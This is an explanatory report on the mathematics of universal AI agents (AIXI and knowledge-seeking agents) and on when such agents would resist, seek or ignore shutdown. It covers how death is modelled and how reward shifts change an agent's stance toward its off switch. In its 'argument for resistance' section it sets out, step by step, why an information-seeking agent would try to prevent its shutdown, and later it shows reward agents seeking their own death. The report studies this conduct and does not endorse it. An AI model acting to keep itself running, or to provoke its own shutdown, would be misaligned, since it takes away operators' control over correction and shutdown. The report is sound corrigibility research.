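# Shutdown Resistance in Agents Whose Only Goal Is Gaining Information

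## What is a knowledge-seeking agent, and why might it resist shutdown?

A knowledge-seeking agent is a mathematical model of an agent whose only goal is to learn about its environment. It has no task or reward, and ranks its possible actions only by how much it expects to learn from them. Computer scientist Laurent Orseau developed the model in 2011 and revised it with two colleagues in 2013. It belongs to the theory of universal agents, a branch of artificial intelligence research on ideal agents with unlimited computing power. In *AIXIjs*, a website that demonstrates scaled-down versions of such agents, Aslanides phrases the field's question as "what would constitute rational behavior if computation weren't an issue?"

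Nobody can build these agents as defined. Researchers study them because it is sometimes possible to prove what they would do, and how they would respond to shutdown matters. An agent learns nothing more once it is switched off. If it values only learning, it seems to have a reason to keep itself running, whatever its operators want.

### Actions, percepts and beliefs

The theory divides time into steps. At step $t$ the agent sends an action $a_t$ to the environment and gets back a percept $e_t$. The percept consists of an observation and, for some agents, a reward, which is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is called the history. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions move the motors in its limbs and wheels, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and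 its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether it has reached a goal.

An environment, in this theory, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. The agent does not know which environment it is in. It has a class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidates, and it attaches to each candidate $\nu$ a weight $w_\nu$, its degree of belief that $\nu$ is the true one. Its overall prediction is the average of all the candidates' predictions, weighted by belief. This is the mixture, written $\xi$ (the formulas here leave out the history and the action to stay short):

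$$\xi(e)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu\,\nu(e)$$

When a percept $e$ arrives, the agent updates by Bayes' rule, replacing each weight $w_\nu$ with $w_\nu\,\nu(e)/\xi(e)$. A candidate gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and its weight becomes zero permanently if it gave the percept probability zero. "Belief" here refers only to these weights, and "learning" only to changes in them.

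The standard reward agent of the theory is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Its class contains all computable environments, and each starts with the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\nu$, so simple environments begin with more belief than complicated ones. (Some of the candidates are semimeasures, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1, a detail that becomes important once an agent can die.) AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards,

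$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k r_k\Big],$$

where the discount factors $\gamma_k$ make later rewards count for less and keep the sum finite. To find that action it looks ahead through every possible continuation of the history, averaging over percepts according to the mixture and taking the best action at each of its own turns. No program can compute $K$, so no program can run AIXI, and experiments use approximations.

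This model places the agent outside its environment, and the two interact only through actions and percepts. Leike points out that the model fits a chess program but often fails for machines in the world, because the world they act on also computes them. An off switch acts on the machinery that the model leaves out. The model can still represent the agent's death to some extent. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Orseau gave the example of a falling anvil. The agent can predict that the anvil will destroy its sensors and effectors, and that it will then receive no information and be unable to act.

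### An agent without a teacher

Orseau criticized AIXI on two grounds. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) argued that AIXI is not fully autonomous because its rewards come from a "teacher" who uses them to define the tasks. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, Orseau (2010) had also proved that AIXI can be suboptimal in a certain sense. A reward-seeking agent has to divide its time between collecting known rewards and looking for better ones, and AIXI can stop looking too early.

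An agent that values only knowledge doesn't have to choose between exploring and collecting reward, because exploring is how it gets what it values. Orseau described this agent as halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction is the ideal prediction method on which AIXI's mixture is based, and it takes no actions. He also proved that, for certain ways of weighting the future, the agent's performance converges to the best possible performance.

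*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a paper by Ring and Orseau from the same year, identified another attraction of knowledge-seeking agents. It gave agents access to a "delusion box", a device between the agent and its environment that lets the agent rewrite its own percepts. A reward agent uses the box to set its reward to the maximum forever. If $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without the box, it will do so at the latest once it believes that the box exists with probability above $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is two thirds when $\bar r$ is one half. The knowledge-seeker has no lasting use for the box, because it already knows whatever it would write there. Orseau said in the MIRI interview that "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", but conceded a few sentences later that this was a little too strong for his 2011 agent.

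### Three scores for learning

The weak point was how the agent measured what it had learned. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) had introduced the knowledge-seeker, and the delusion-box paper gave it the utility $u(h)=-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of all environments still consistent with the history $h$. As the agent rules out environments, $\rho(h)$ falls and the utility rises. This utility lies between −1 and 0, although the paper requires utilities to lie between 0 and 1. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses $1-\rho(h)$ instead, which is never negative. Adding 1 to every utility doesn't change the agent's decisions as long as all the futures it compares contain the same number of utilities.

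Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set out the three scores that came of this work in one notation. For a single percept $e$ they amount to:

- Square: $u(e)=-\xi(e)$. Its expected value is $-\sum_e \xi(e)^2$, hence the name.
- Shannon entropy: $u(e)=-\log_2 \xi(e)$. Its expected value is the entropy of the mixture, the usual measure in bits of how unpredictable the next percept is.
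- Information gain: the divergence of the new beliefs from the old, $u(e)=\sum_\nu w(\nu|e)\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu|e)}{w_\nu}$, where $w(\nu|e)$ is the weight of $\nu$ after the update.

An agent with the square or the Shannon score seeks out percepts to which its mixture assigns low probability. That makes sense if every candidate environment is deterministic. Each candidate predicts one percept with certainty, so the mixture can be uncertain only because the agent doesn't know which candidate is true, and a surprising percept always rules out at least one candidate. Once the class includes environments with real randomness, an improbable percept can tell the agent nothing about which candidate is true. Orseau's example was a detuned television. The agent could not have predicted the pattern in any frame of static, so the 2011 agent may keep watching forever.

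A small example shows where the scores differ (own calculation; *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a similar pair of environments for another purpose). Suppose the agent gives weight ½ to each of two environments, A and B. It can run a test, which returns 0 in A and 1 in B; idle, which returns 0 in both; or toss a fair coin, which returns 0 or 1 at random in both.

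| Action | Percept in A | Percept in B | Expected square score | Expected entropy | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Toss | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | −0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The mixture gives each result of the test probability ½. If the result is 0, the weight of A rises from ½ to 1 and that of B falls to 0, so the divergence is $1\cdot\log_2(1/\tfrac12)=1$ bit. A result of 1 also gives 1 bit, with A and B exchanged. Idling changes no weights, so its gain is $\log_2 1=0$. The coin toss changes no weights either, since after a 0 the weight of A is still $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12/\tfrac12=\tfrac12$. But the toss is as unpredictable as the test, so it gets the same square and Shannon scores. After one test, the agent knows everything there is to know about A and B, and repeating the test yields nothing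 more, while the coin keeps yielding 1 bit of entropy at every step. If the coin were replaced with 256 equally likely patterns of static, the noise would yield 8 bits of entropy per step, and an entropy-seeker planning one step ahead would prefer it to the test from the beginning.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, put information gain in place of entropy for this reason. Substituting Bayes' rule into the definition shows why it works. The gain that the agent expects from its next percept comes to

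$$\sum_e \xi(e)\sum_\nu w(\nu|e)\log_2\frac{w(\nu|e)}{w_\nu}=\sum_\nu w_\nu\sum_e \nu(e)\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

and the right-hand side is the average divergence of each candidate's prediction from the mixture's. Where all candidates predict the same thing, however random that thing is, $\nu(e)=\xi(e)$ and the sum is zero. The agent expects to learn only where its candidates disagree. The entropy of the mixture is this same quantity plus the average entropy of the candidates themselves, which is pure noise. In a class of deterministic environments the noise term vanishes, and there, as Leike notes, the entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents coincide.

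Aslanides and colleagues, like Leike, define information gain slightly differently, as the drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The two versions are equal on average, but on a single percept they can differ even in sign. Suppose the agent gives environment A a weight of 0.9 and environment B a weight of 0.1, then consults a sensor that names the true environment nine times in ten. If the sensor says B, the weights move to 50:50. The agent is now less certain, so the entropy version gives a loss of 0.53 bits, while the divergence gives a gain of 0.74. Averaged over both possible readings, each version gives 0.21 bits (own calculation). An argument that relies on information gain never being negative should therefore use either the expected gain or the divergence.

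Aslanides and colleagues also ran approximate versions of all three agents in a simulated maze of ten by ten tiles, with fifty runs for each agent and a look-ahead of six steps. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward at random, three times in four. In one set of runs, the agents knew the maze's layout but not where the dispenser was. Once they had found it, only its random rewards remained unpredictable, and the square and Shannon agents stayed beside it. The information-seeking agent had nothing more to learn and wandered at random, accidentally covering slightly more of the maze. When the agents also had to learn the layout, the information-seeking agent's lead in exploration was much larger. In one such run, it found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had covered more than 90% of the maze by step 440. The mazes were small and the look-aheads short, but the agents behaved as their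 formulas predict.

### The argument for resistance

Shutdown means the permanent end of the agent's percepts and actions, which the formal papers call death. A pause followed by a restart does not count. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by its operators without trying to prevent or cause either. An agent that provokes its operators into switching it off is not corrigible, because it is interfering with a decision that should be theirs. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a similar agent, one that is indifferent to changes in its values, "neither seeking to block nor encourage" them. Formal definitions of corrigibility set further conditions, but they are not needed to state the problem.

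Ring and Orseau came near the argument in 2011. They let the environment overwrite the agent's code, so that an agent could lose the ability to pursue its goal, and they compared each agent with a "survival agent" that cares only about keeping its original code. With a delusion box at hand, the ideal reward agent turned out, in a simplified case, to behave exactly like the survival agent. The knowledge-seeker did not, because staying intact does not by itself bring it anything new. But it "also tries to survive", they concluded, since it has to stay intact to go on choosing its actions intelligently, and the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous". They offered this as informal argument more than proof, and death in their model is a rewriting of the agent, after which percepts may well continue. Carried over to shutdown and spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

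1. Shutdown ends the agent's percepts.
2. Without percepts the agent learns nothing.
3. The information gain that the agent expects from any further percept is never negative.
4. So staying on is never worse for the agent than shutdown, and usually better.
5. An agent that can influence its shutdown will therefore try to prevent it.

Premise 1 is true by definition. Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, because an agent that updates by Bayes' rule changes its beliefs only when it receives a percept, so it gains no information without one. But Premise 2 also assumes that the steps after shutdown count as zero in the agent's total, which is a modeling choice.

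Premise 3 follows from Gibbs' inequality, a standard result of information theory that says a divergence between two probability distributions cannot be negative. The inequality assumes probabilities that sum to 1, so anyone who models death as missing probability has to prove the premise again. The premise also applies only to information gain. The Shannon score cannot be negative either, but the square score in its original form is never positive, so step 4 does not follow for an agent with that score.

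Step 4 must extend the argument from single percepts to whole futures. If the future after shutdown is worth zero, it follows quickly that staying on is never worse than shutting down. The claim that staying on is usually better holds only while the agent still expects its candidate hypotheses to make different predictions about something it can observe.

Step 5 is the most demanding. The agent's class must contain environments in which shutdown happens and the agent's actions affect its probability, and the agent must give those environments enough weight to act on them. Guarding a switch also takes time away from exploring, so the agent will do it only if it expects to learn more in the time it gains by preventing shutdown.

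## How is an agent's death written into the mathematics?

The argument for resistance begins with the end of the agent's percepts, which AIXI's mathematics already allows. Some of the environments in AIXI's mixture can stop sending percepts. These environments are included because no method exists for excluding them, not because anyone meant to model death.

### Why the probabilities fall short of 1

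Building AIXI's mixture requires a list of the programs that compute its candidate environments. A program defines a complete environment only if it produces percepts forever, but some programs halt and others loop without further output. For example, a program could check the even numbers above 2 in order, sending one percept for each that is the sum of two primes and halting at the first exception (own example). It would send percepts forever only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. An algorithm that could determine whether any given program produces percepts forever would solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can.

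Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, draw the consequence: since nobody can filter out the programs that stop, the mixture has to take them in. With them come semimeasures. A semimeasure $\nu$ assigns each history $h$ a number $\nu(h)$ such that

$$\nu(h)\;\ge\;\sum_e \nu(he),$$

where $he$ is $h$ followed by the percept $e$ (the formula leaves out the actions). As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) emphasizes, $\nu(h)$ is the probability of a sequence that begins with $h$. A sequence that begins with $he$ also begins with $h$, so the left side can never be the smaller one. It is larger when the sequence may end at $h$.

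Leike and Hutter studied what happens when the stopping programs are removed from the predictor used in Solomonoff induction. A computer can approach that predictor's probability for a string from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell}$ to the total whenever a program of length $\ell$ has output the string. To exclude programs that stop later, it would have to subtract some of these contributions, but it has no general way to determine whether a program without new output will produce more. Leike and Hutter proved that for at least one universal machine (the reference computer that runs the programs), no algorithm can even produce a series of guesses that converges to the probability without the stopping programs. They expect the same for every universal machine.

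The gap occurs after every history. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) point out in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that Solomonoff's predictor leaves some probability for the sequence to end after every finite string. AIXI's mixture has the same defect. Read literally, it assigns some probability at every step to the agent's percepts stopping now.

### Measure loss as a chance of death

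The measure loss of an environment $\nu$, after a history $h$ and an action $a$, is the probability missing at that step:

$$L_\nu(ha)=1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid ha).$$

Suppose the agent pulls a lever, and the environment returns a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and a reward of 3 with probability 0.3. No other percept is possible, and these probabilities sum to 0.8, so the measure loss is 0.2. A mixture's loss is the average of its candidate environments' losses, weighted by the agent's belief in each. If the agent gives this environment a weight of 0.1 and an environment with no loss the remaining 0.9, its mixture has a loss of 0.02 (own calculation).

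The formula does not specify what the missing 0.2 means. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) mentioned two possible interpretations, that the environment ends or that the agent dies, but added that "nothing hinges on the interpretation". They saw semimeasures mainly as a technical trick.

A year later, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, made death the official meaning of measure loss. By their definition, an agent dies at step $t$ if the environment does not produce the percept $e_t$, and the measure loss is the probability that this happens. They chose this definition because an agent in this theory is a policy, a function that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action. Without $e_t$, the function has no input, so the agent takes no next action and the interaction stops.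 The definition fits shutdown closely. It is also very flexible, because for any sequence of death probabilities, infinitely many semimeasures have exactly those losses.

Martin and colleagues also considered a definition of death under which percepts keep arriving. A death state here is a trap that the agent can never leave, and in which it receives the same percept $e^d$ with probability 1 at every later step, whatever it does. This percept consists of an observation $o^d$, which the agent can do nothing with, and a reward $r^d$. Only the reward matters, because it determines how good or bad death looks from outside the trap. A model could represent Orseau's anvil either as a missing percept or as the unchanging signal of a broken sensor.

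### From a missing percept to a death state

An environment could have both a death state and some measure loss, and an agent in it could then die in two ways. Martin and colleagues dealt with this by translating missing percepts into death states. For any environment $\mu$ they construct an equivalent environment $\mu'$:

1. Add a new percept $e^d$, which never occurs in $\mu$, to the set of possible percepts.
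2. Attach a reward of 0 to it.
3. Keep $\mu$'s probability for every old percept.
4. Give $e^d$ the probability that was missing, $L_\mu(ha)$.
5. Once $e^d$ has arrived, let it arrive at every later step with probability 1.

For the lever this gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to 1. The probabilities sum to 1 after every other history too, so $\mu'$ is an ordinary probability measure. The agent enters the death state in $\mu'$ with the same probability that it would receive no percept in $\mu$.

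Theorem 5 of the paper states that every policy has the same value in $\mu$ as in $\mu'$, so a reward agent behaves the same way in both. The value of a policy $\pi$ after a history $h$ of $t-1$ steps is its expected discounted reward,

$$V^\pi_\mu(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k\ge t}\;\sum_{e_t\dots e_k}\gamma_k\,r_k\,\mu(e_t\dots e_k\mid h),$$

where $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of all discount factors from step $t$ on. The idea of the proof is to sort the terms of this sum. Some belong to percept sequences without $e^d$, and steps 3 and 4 of the construction leave the probabilities of these sequences unchanged. In all other terms the percept at step $k$ is $e^d$, since $e^d$ repeats forever once it has arrived. Its reward is 0, so each of these terms is $\gamma_k\cdot 0=0$. The death state adds nothing to the sum, and the two values are equal.

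Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment is a convenient test. The agent has two actions, 1 and 2, and its reward equals the number of the action. Action 1 is safe. After action 2 there is a probability of ½ that no percept arrives and the interaction ends. The discount factors are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. A policy that always takes action 1 collects

$$1\cdot\tfrac12+1\cdot\tfrac14+1\cdot\tfrac18+\dots=1.$$

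A policy that always takes action 2 gets its first reward with probability ½, its second with probability ¼, and so on:

$$2\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+2\cdot\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14+2\cdot\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac18+\dots=\tfrac12+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{32}+\dots=\tfrac23.$$

A death state with reward 0 gives the same two numbers, because the steps after death add zeros to the second sum. The agent prefers the smaller reward and stays alive.

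Theorem 5 depends on which value function the agent maximizes. AIXI's older, iterative value function adds up the rewards of all histories that reach a fixed horizon $m$, then lets $m$ grow without limit. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter showed that this function behaves strangely when histories can end. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward $\varepsilon$, followed by zeros forever. The iterative function gives the first action a value of 0, because no history that starts with it reaches a distant horizon, so the agent chooses the second. In the perilous environment, the same function would give "always 2" a value of 0 instead of ⅔ (own calculation). Leike and Hutter replaced it with the recursive function above, which also counts rewards received before the environment ends. They did so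 mainly because the recursive function is easier to approximate, and they declined to debate whether a real environment might end. The two functions agree for environments that cannot end.

Martin and colleagues correctly conclude from the theorem that an agent whose mixture is a semimeasure acts as if death had a reward of 0, although that number appears nowhere in its definition, and that the agent can take death into account without representing it explicitly. Their further claim, that the agreement of two such different definitions should raise our confidence in both, is weaker than it looks, since step 2 of the construction makes them agree by setting the death reward to 0. With any other number the definitions would disagree, which is also why adding a constant to every ordinary reward can change a reward agent's attitude to death. The proof is about sums of rewards, so it does not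 carry over to an agent that has none.

### Ignorance instead of death

Wyeth and Hutter doubt what they call the "mainstream" view, which interprets measure loss as a chance of death. They know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. Wyeth also wrote in *AIXI with general utility functions*, a forum post on the paper, that the interpretation still lacks sufficient justification.

Their alternative is to treat the mixture as a practical way of pooling predictions, without supposing that any candidate is true. A program that stops has then run out of predictions, and the missing probability is a flaw in the predictor. Stopping would mean the end of the world only if one took the candidate literally, as a hypothesis about how the world produces percepts. For example, the program that checks even numbers would halt only if it found an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, and it is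 hard to see why that should harm anybody's hardware.

The doubt is strongest for mixtures. When a theorist specifies a single environment, such as the perilous one, they can define its missing probability as the chance of death, and Martin and colleagues' definition works well. AIXI's mixture, however, adds up the missing probability from all programs that stop, for whatever reason. Some of these programs may be good models of an operator switching the agent off, but their share can't be identified from the total.

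If missing probability expresses ignorance, the agent has a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. The theory of imprecise probability calls this a credal set. Wyeth and Hutter use the set of all probability measures $p$ with $p(A)\ge\nu(A)$ for every event $A$. Each measure in the set distributes the probability missing after a history over the possible continuations of that history. For the lever, the missing 0.2 may go to either reward or be split between them. The probability of the reward of 1 then lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and that of the reward of 3 between 0.3 and 0.5.

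An agent with a set of distributions needs a rule for turning them into one value. Wyeth and Hutter investigate the Choquet integral, named after the French mathematician Gustave Choquet. For a quantity $f$ that is never negative, it is

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(f\ge b)\,db.$$

For each level $b$, the formula takes the probability the agent can guarantee for $f$ being at least $b$, then integrates these probabilities over all levels. With an ordinary probability measure, this gives the usual expected value. With the lever, a percept always arrives on this reading, and the reward is then at least 1, so $\nu(f\ge b)=1$ for levels up to 1. Between 1 and 3, only the higher reward is high enough, and the agent can guarantee it a probability of only 0.3. The integral is therefore $1\cdot1+2\cdot0.3=1.6$ (own calculation).

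The agent gets the same number by taking the expected value under the worst distribution in its credal set. That distribution gives all of the missing 0.2 to the lower reward, so the expected value is $0.7\cdot1+0.3\cdot3=1.6$. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved that, for semimeasures of this kind and bounded $f$, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected value in the set. An agent that maximizes the Choquet integral therefore chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected value.

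Wyeth and Hutter then prove that if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward, the Choquet integral of the discounted reward sum equals the recursive value function in Theorem 5. The worst outcome after any history is then a reward of 0 forever, which is also what a death state with reward 0 gives. AIXI's rewards usually lie between 0 and 1. If 0 is possible, an AIXI that expects to die with some probability and an AIXI that is cautious about what it cannot predict will assign the same value to any given policy, so observing their behavior could not show which reading is right.

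They differ when the lowest possible reward is not 0, as in the perilous environment, where it is 1. Under the Choquet integral, a history that breaks off continues in the worst case with a reward of 1 at every step. "Always 2" breaks off after exactly $n$ rewards with probability $2^{-(n+1)}$. The $n$ rewards of 2 together with the worst continuation are worth $2-2^{-n}$, so the value of the policy is

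$$\sum_{n\ge0}2^{-(n+1)}\left(2-2^{-n}\right)=2-\tfrac23=\tfrac43$$

This value (calculated for this report; the paper notes only that the Choquet value is higher than ⅔) is more than the 1 from always taking action 1, so the agent now prefers the action that was too dangerous under the death reading. For reward agents, the two readings differ only in the reward for the death state, which is 0 on the death reading and the lowest possible reward on the cautious one.

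The weak point of this alternative is its caution. As Wyeth and Hutter say, ignorance alone is no reason to expect the worst. They describe their analysis as exploratory and suggest looking for a well-founded way to rescale the probabilities instead.

### What a finished history is worth

The second half of their paper extends AIXI from rewards to other goals, including seeking knowledge. A general utility function assigns a number to a whole history. On the death reading, some histories are finite, so the function has to cover them too, and the theorist has to decide what value to give a history that ends at, say, step 10.

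Wyeth and Hutter prove that each semimeasure corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability measure over finite and infinite histories together. In that measure, the probability that the history ends exactly at $h$ is $\nu(h)-\sum_e\nu(he)$, the probability missing from the semimeasure at that point. The value of a policy is then its expected utility. Martin and colleagues' reward of 0 corresponds to one of many possible utility functions, which values a finite history at the discounted rewards received before its end. Another utility function could add a bonus for a quick end or a penalty for any end at all.

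The utility must be continuous, which roughly means that the first $n$ steps of a history determine its utility more and more closely as $n$ grows. Without this condition there may be no best policy. In one of the paper's examples, the agent receives a single undiscounted reward of $1-1/t$ at the step $t$ when it first takes a certain action. The agent should take the action at some point, but waiting one more step is always better.

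The choice of reading also affects how well a computer could approximate the agent. If a computer can approximate the utility function from below, it can do the same for the Choquet value, which helps in proving that some computable versions of AIXI converge to the ideal. The value function on the death reading generally lacks this property when rewards can be negative. This gives the Choquet value only a modest advantage, because existing results on approximating AIXI need only weaker properties. The death reading, however, can express more, because most ways of assigning utilities to finite histories do not correspond to any Choquet integral.

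Wyeth and Hutter say their framework covers Orseau's square and Shannon agents, but it does not determine what a finished history is worth to such an agent. Much of a knowledge-seeker's attitude to shutdown will depend on how that value is set.

### Rescaling the gap away

Normalization removes the gap before anyone has to interpret it. Ray Solomonoff, the inventor of Solomonoff induction, divided each probability by the total that remains:

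$$\nu_{\text{norm}}(e\mid ha)=\frac{\nu(e\mid ha)}{1-L_\nu(ha)}.$$

The lever's probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.625 and 0.375, and the expected reward is 1.75. Their ratio stays the same, but they now sum to 1, so no probability is left for a missing percept.

There are other ways to close the gap, but Lattimore and colleagues call Solomonoff's method "philosophically and technically the most attractive". The choice of method can change the agent's predictions (own calculation). Suppose the agent gives weight ½ each to an environment that always returns a reward of 1 and to one that returns a reward of 3 with probability ½ and otherwise returns nothing. The mixture gives the two rewards probabilities of ½ and ¼, which normalize to ⅔ and ⅓. If the agent instead normalized each environment before mixing them, each reward would have a probability of ½. The results differ because Solomonoff's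 method gives less weight to the predictions of an environment that often returns nothing.

The best evidence for normalizing comes from prediction. Lattimore and colleagues considered sequences of bits in which the odd bits are arbitrary and each even bit repeats the odd bit before it. The probability that the normalized predictor gives to the correct even bit converges to 1. The unnormalized predictor can fail, because on some of these sequences, at infinitely many even positions, it still gives a substantial probability to the sequence ending. This also counts against interpreting that probability as an estimated risk of death. Such an estimate should fall as the sequence continues, but here it never settles near zero. However, these sequences are incomputable, and AIXI's theory normally assumes a computable environment.

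The proof of the positive result relied on an unpublished theorem from a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, found no public version of it and gave a new proof for a slightly narrower class of patterns, with the first bounds on how fast the errors shrink. For repeated bits, the errors go to zero, but so slowly that their sum can be infinite. Raising each error to any fixed power above 1 makes the sum finite. They confirm that dividing by the remaining total is important for such patterns, although they think only some versions of the unnormalized predictor fail.

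A drawback of normalization for agents is that it makes even a dangerous environment count as safe, which Martin and colleagues define as having no measure loss after any history. The formula also breaks down where death is certain, because it then divides zero by zero (own observation). AIXI's mixture avoids that problem because it gives every percept some probability. Normalization doesn't change death states, since they have no missing probability to rescale. AIXI's class contains programs that send the same percept forever after some event, so a normalized AIXI can still expect to end up in a death state, though it can't expect its percepts to stop.

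The table applies the three readings to the lever and to the perilous environment, where "always 1" is worth 1 on every reading.

| Reading | Missing probability | Expected reward from the lever | Value of "always 2" | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Chance that the percepts end, with reward 0 from then on | 1.4 | ⅔ | Always 1 |
| Ignorance, with the Choquet integral | Probability that could belong to any continuation, valued at the worst one | 1.6 | 4⁄3 | Always 2 |
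| Rescaled away | Shared among the remaining percepts in proportion | 1.75 | 2 | Always 2 |

Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards would change the second row to 1.4, ⅔ and "always 1", even if neither environment ever gave a reward of 0 (own calculation).

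## Why can shifting rewards make a reward agent seek, avoid or ignore shutdown?

A reward shift adds the same constant to every reward. For an agent that cannot die, this changes the value of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged, so it doesn't matter where zero falls on the reward scale. *On the Computability of AIXI* gives this as the usual rule and also allows the rewards to be multiplied by a constant, which must be positive because a negative one would reverse the ranking. The rule holds only if the environment is a measure, with probabilities that sum to 1. It fails for AIXI because AIXI's mixture isn't a measure.

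### Where the rule breaks

The failure is visible in the value function. After a shift of $c$, the value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ becomes

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k\ge t}\;\sum_{e_t\dots e_k}\gamma_k\,(r_k+c)\,\nu(e_t\dots e_k\mid h)=V^\pi_\nu(h)+c\,S^\pi_\nu(h),$$

where $S$ is the share of the discounted future in which the agent can expect to receive percepts (own derivation). If the percepts never stop, $S=1$ for every policy, and all values move by $c$. If they can stop, $S$ is smaller for policies that risk death, and the shift changes their values by less. The agent receives the extra $c$ only while it is alive. Death contributed 0 before the shift and still contributes 0 after it.

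In the perilous environment, where action 2 doubles the reward but ends the interaction half the time, "always 1" has $S=1$ and "always 2" has $S=\tfrac13$. Their values after a shift are $1+c$ and $(2+c)/3$, which are equal at $c=-\tfrac12$ (own calculation). The agent chooses action 1 when $c$ is above that point and action 2 when it is below. At $c=-0.75$, for example, it risks ending the interaction even though both rewards are still positive.

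Shifting rewards can have the same effect in any task that can end. Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for every step it spends in a maze and no further reward once it leaves. It will head for the exit. If its designer adds 2 to every reward, the robot gets 1 for every step in the maze and does best by never leaving. Martin and colleagues call it surprising that a universal agent's behavior depends on the range of its rewards, but the maze example makes this a little less surprising. AIXI differs from the robot in that the possibility of an ending comes from the programs that stop, rather than from a designer.

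### What certain death is worth

Martin and colleagues study an agent called AIμ, which knows the true environment $\mu$ from the start and so has nothing to learn, to show that the semimeasure alone causes the effect. They assume that after every history at least one action has a nonzero value. Their results concern actions with a measure loss of 1, after which no percept can arrive.

Such an action has value 0 for any policy and any rewards (Lemma 6). The value is a sum over possible next percepts, where each term is multiplied by that percept's probability, and all of these probabilities are 0.

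By Theorem 7, AIμ avoids certain immediate death when rewards are bounded and never negative. By assumption, some action has a nonzero value, which must be positive because no reward is negative. The fatal action has value 0 by Lemma 6, so it cannot be the best one.

By Theorem 8, if rewards are bounded and always negative, AIμ takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Death has a value of 0, while every other action has a value below 0, because it leaves some chance of a percept and every percept brings a negative reward.

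With the usual rewards between 0 and 1, death is therefore the worst possible outcome. Subtracting 1 from each reward shifts the range to between −1 and 0, which makes death the best possible outcome.

Martin and colleagues introduce Theorem 8 as a result about "non-positive" rewards, which is slightly too broad. The theorem rightly requires rewards below 0, because an agent that can idle forever at a reward of 0 has no reason to prefer death to idling. Their assumption about non-zero values also excludes situations in which every action is worth exactly 0, because these contain "no interesting decision". These situations matter for shutdown, though, because an agent in one of them has no preference about its off switch.

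Both theorems are also limited to death before the next percept. Suppose one action brings a reward of 1 and then certain death one step later, while another brings 0.1 at every step forever. With discount factors of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the first is worth 0.5 and the second 0.1 (own calculation). The agent therefore chooses the reward of 1 followed by certain death, even though all its rewards are positive.

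### The crossing point

There must be a point between avoiding death and seeking it where the agent does neither. Martin and colleagues have no theorem about that point, but its existence follows from Lemma 6. Suppose an agent can press a button that shuts it down at once, and otherwise expects a reward of 0.6 at every step forever. Staying on is worth 0.6 and pressing the button is worth 0. A shift of −0.6 lowers the value of staying on to 0, so the agent becomes indifferent. A shift of −1 lowers it to −0.4, so the agent presses the button.

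The table adds two agents with different prospects (own calculation). Each cell shows the value of staying on after the shift; shutdown is worth 0.

| Expected reward per step | No shift | Shift of −0.5 | Shift of −0.6 | Shift of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8, avoids | 0.3, avoids | 0.2, avoids | −0.2, seeks |
| 0.6 | 0.6, avoids | 0.1, avoids | 0, indifferent | −0.4, seeks |
| 0.3 | 0.3, avoids | −0.2, seeks | −0.3, seeks | −0.7, seeks |

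Only one of the twelve cells shows indifference. The three rows could also describe a single agent at different times, since its prospects change with what happens to it. Under a shift of −0.5, it avoids shutdown while it expects 0.8 per step and seeks shutdown once it expects only 0.3. Even a tiny change can end indifference: under a shift of −0.6, if the agent's prospects slip from 0.6 to 0.59, shutdown becomes better by 0.01, and an agent that maximizes value will seek it, however small the difference.

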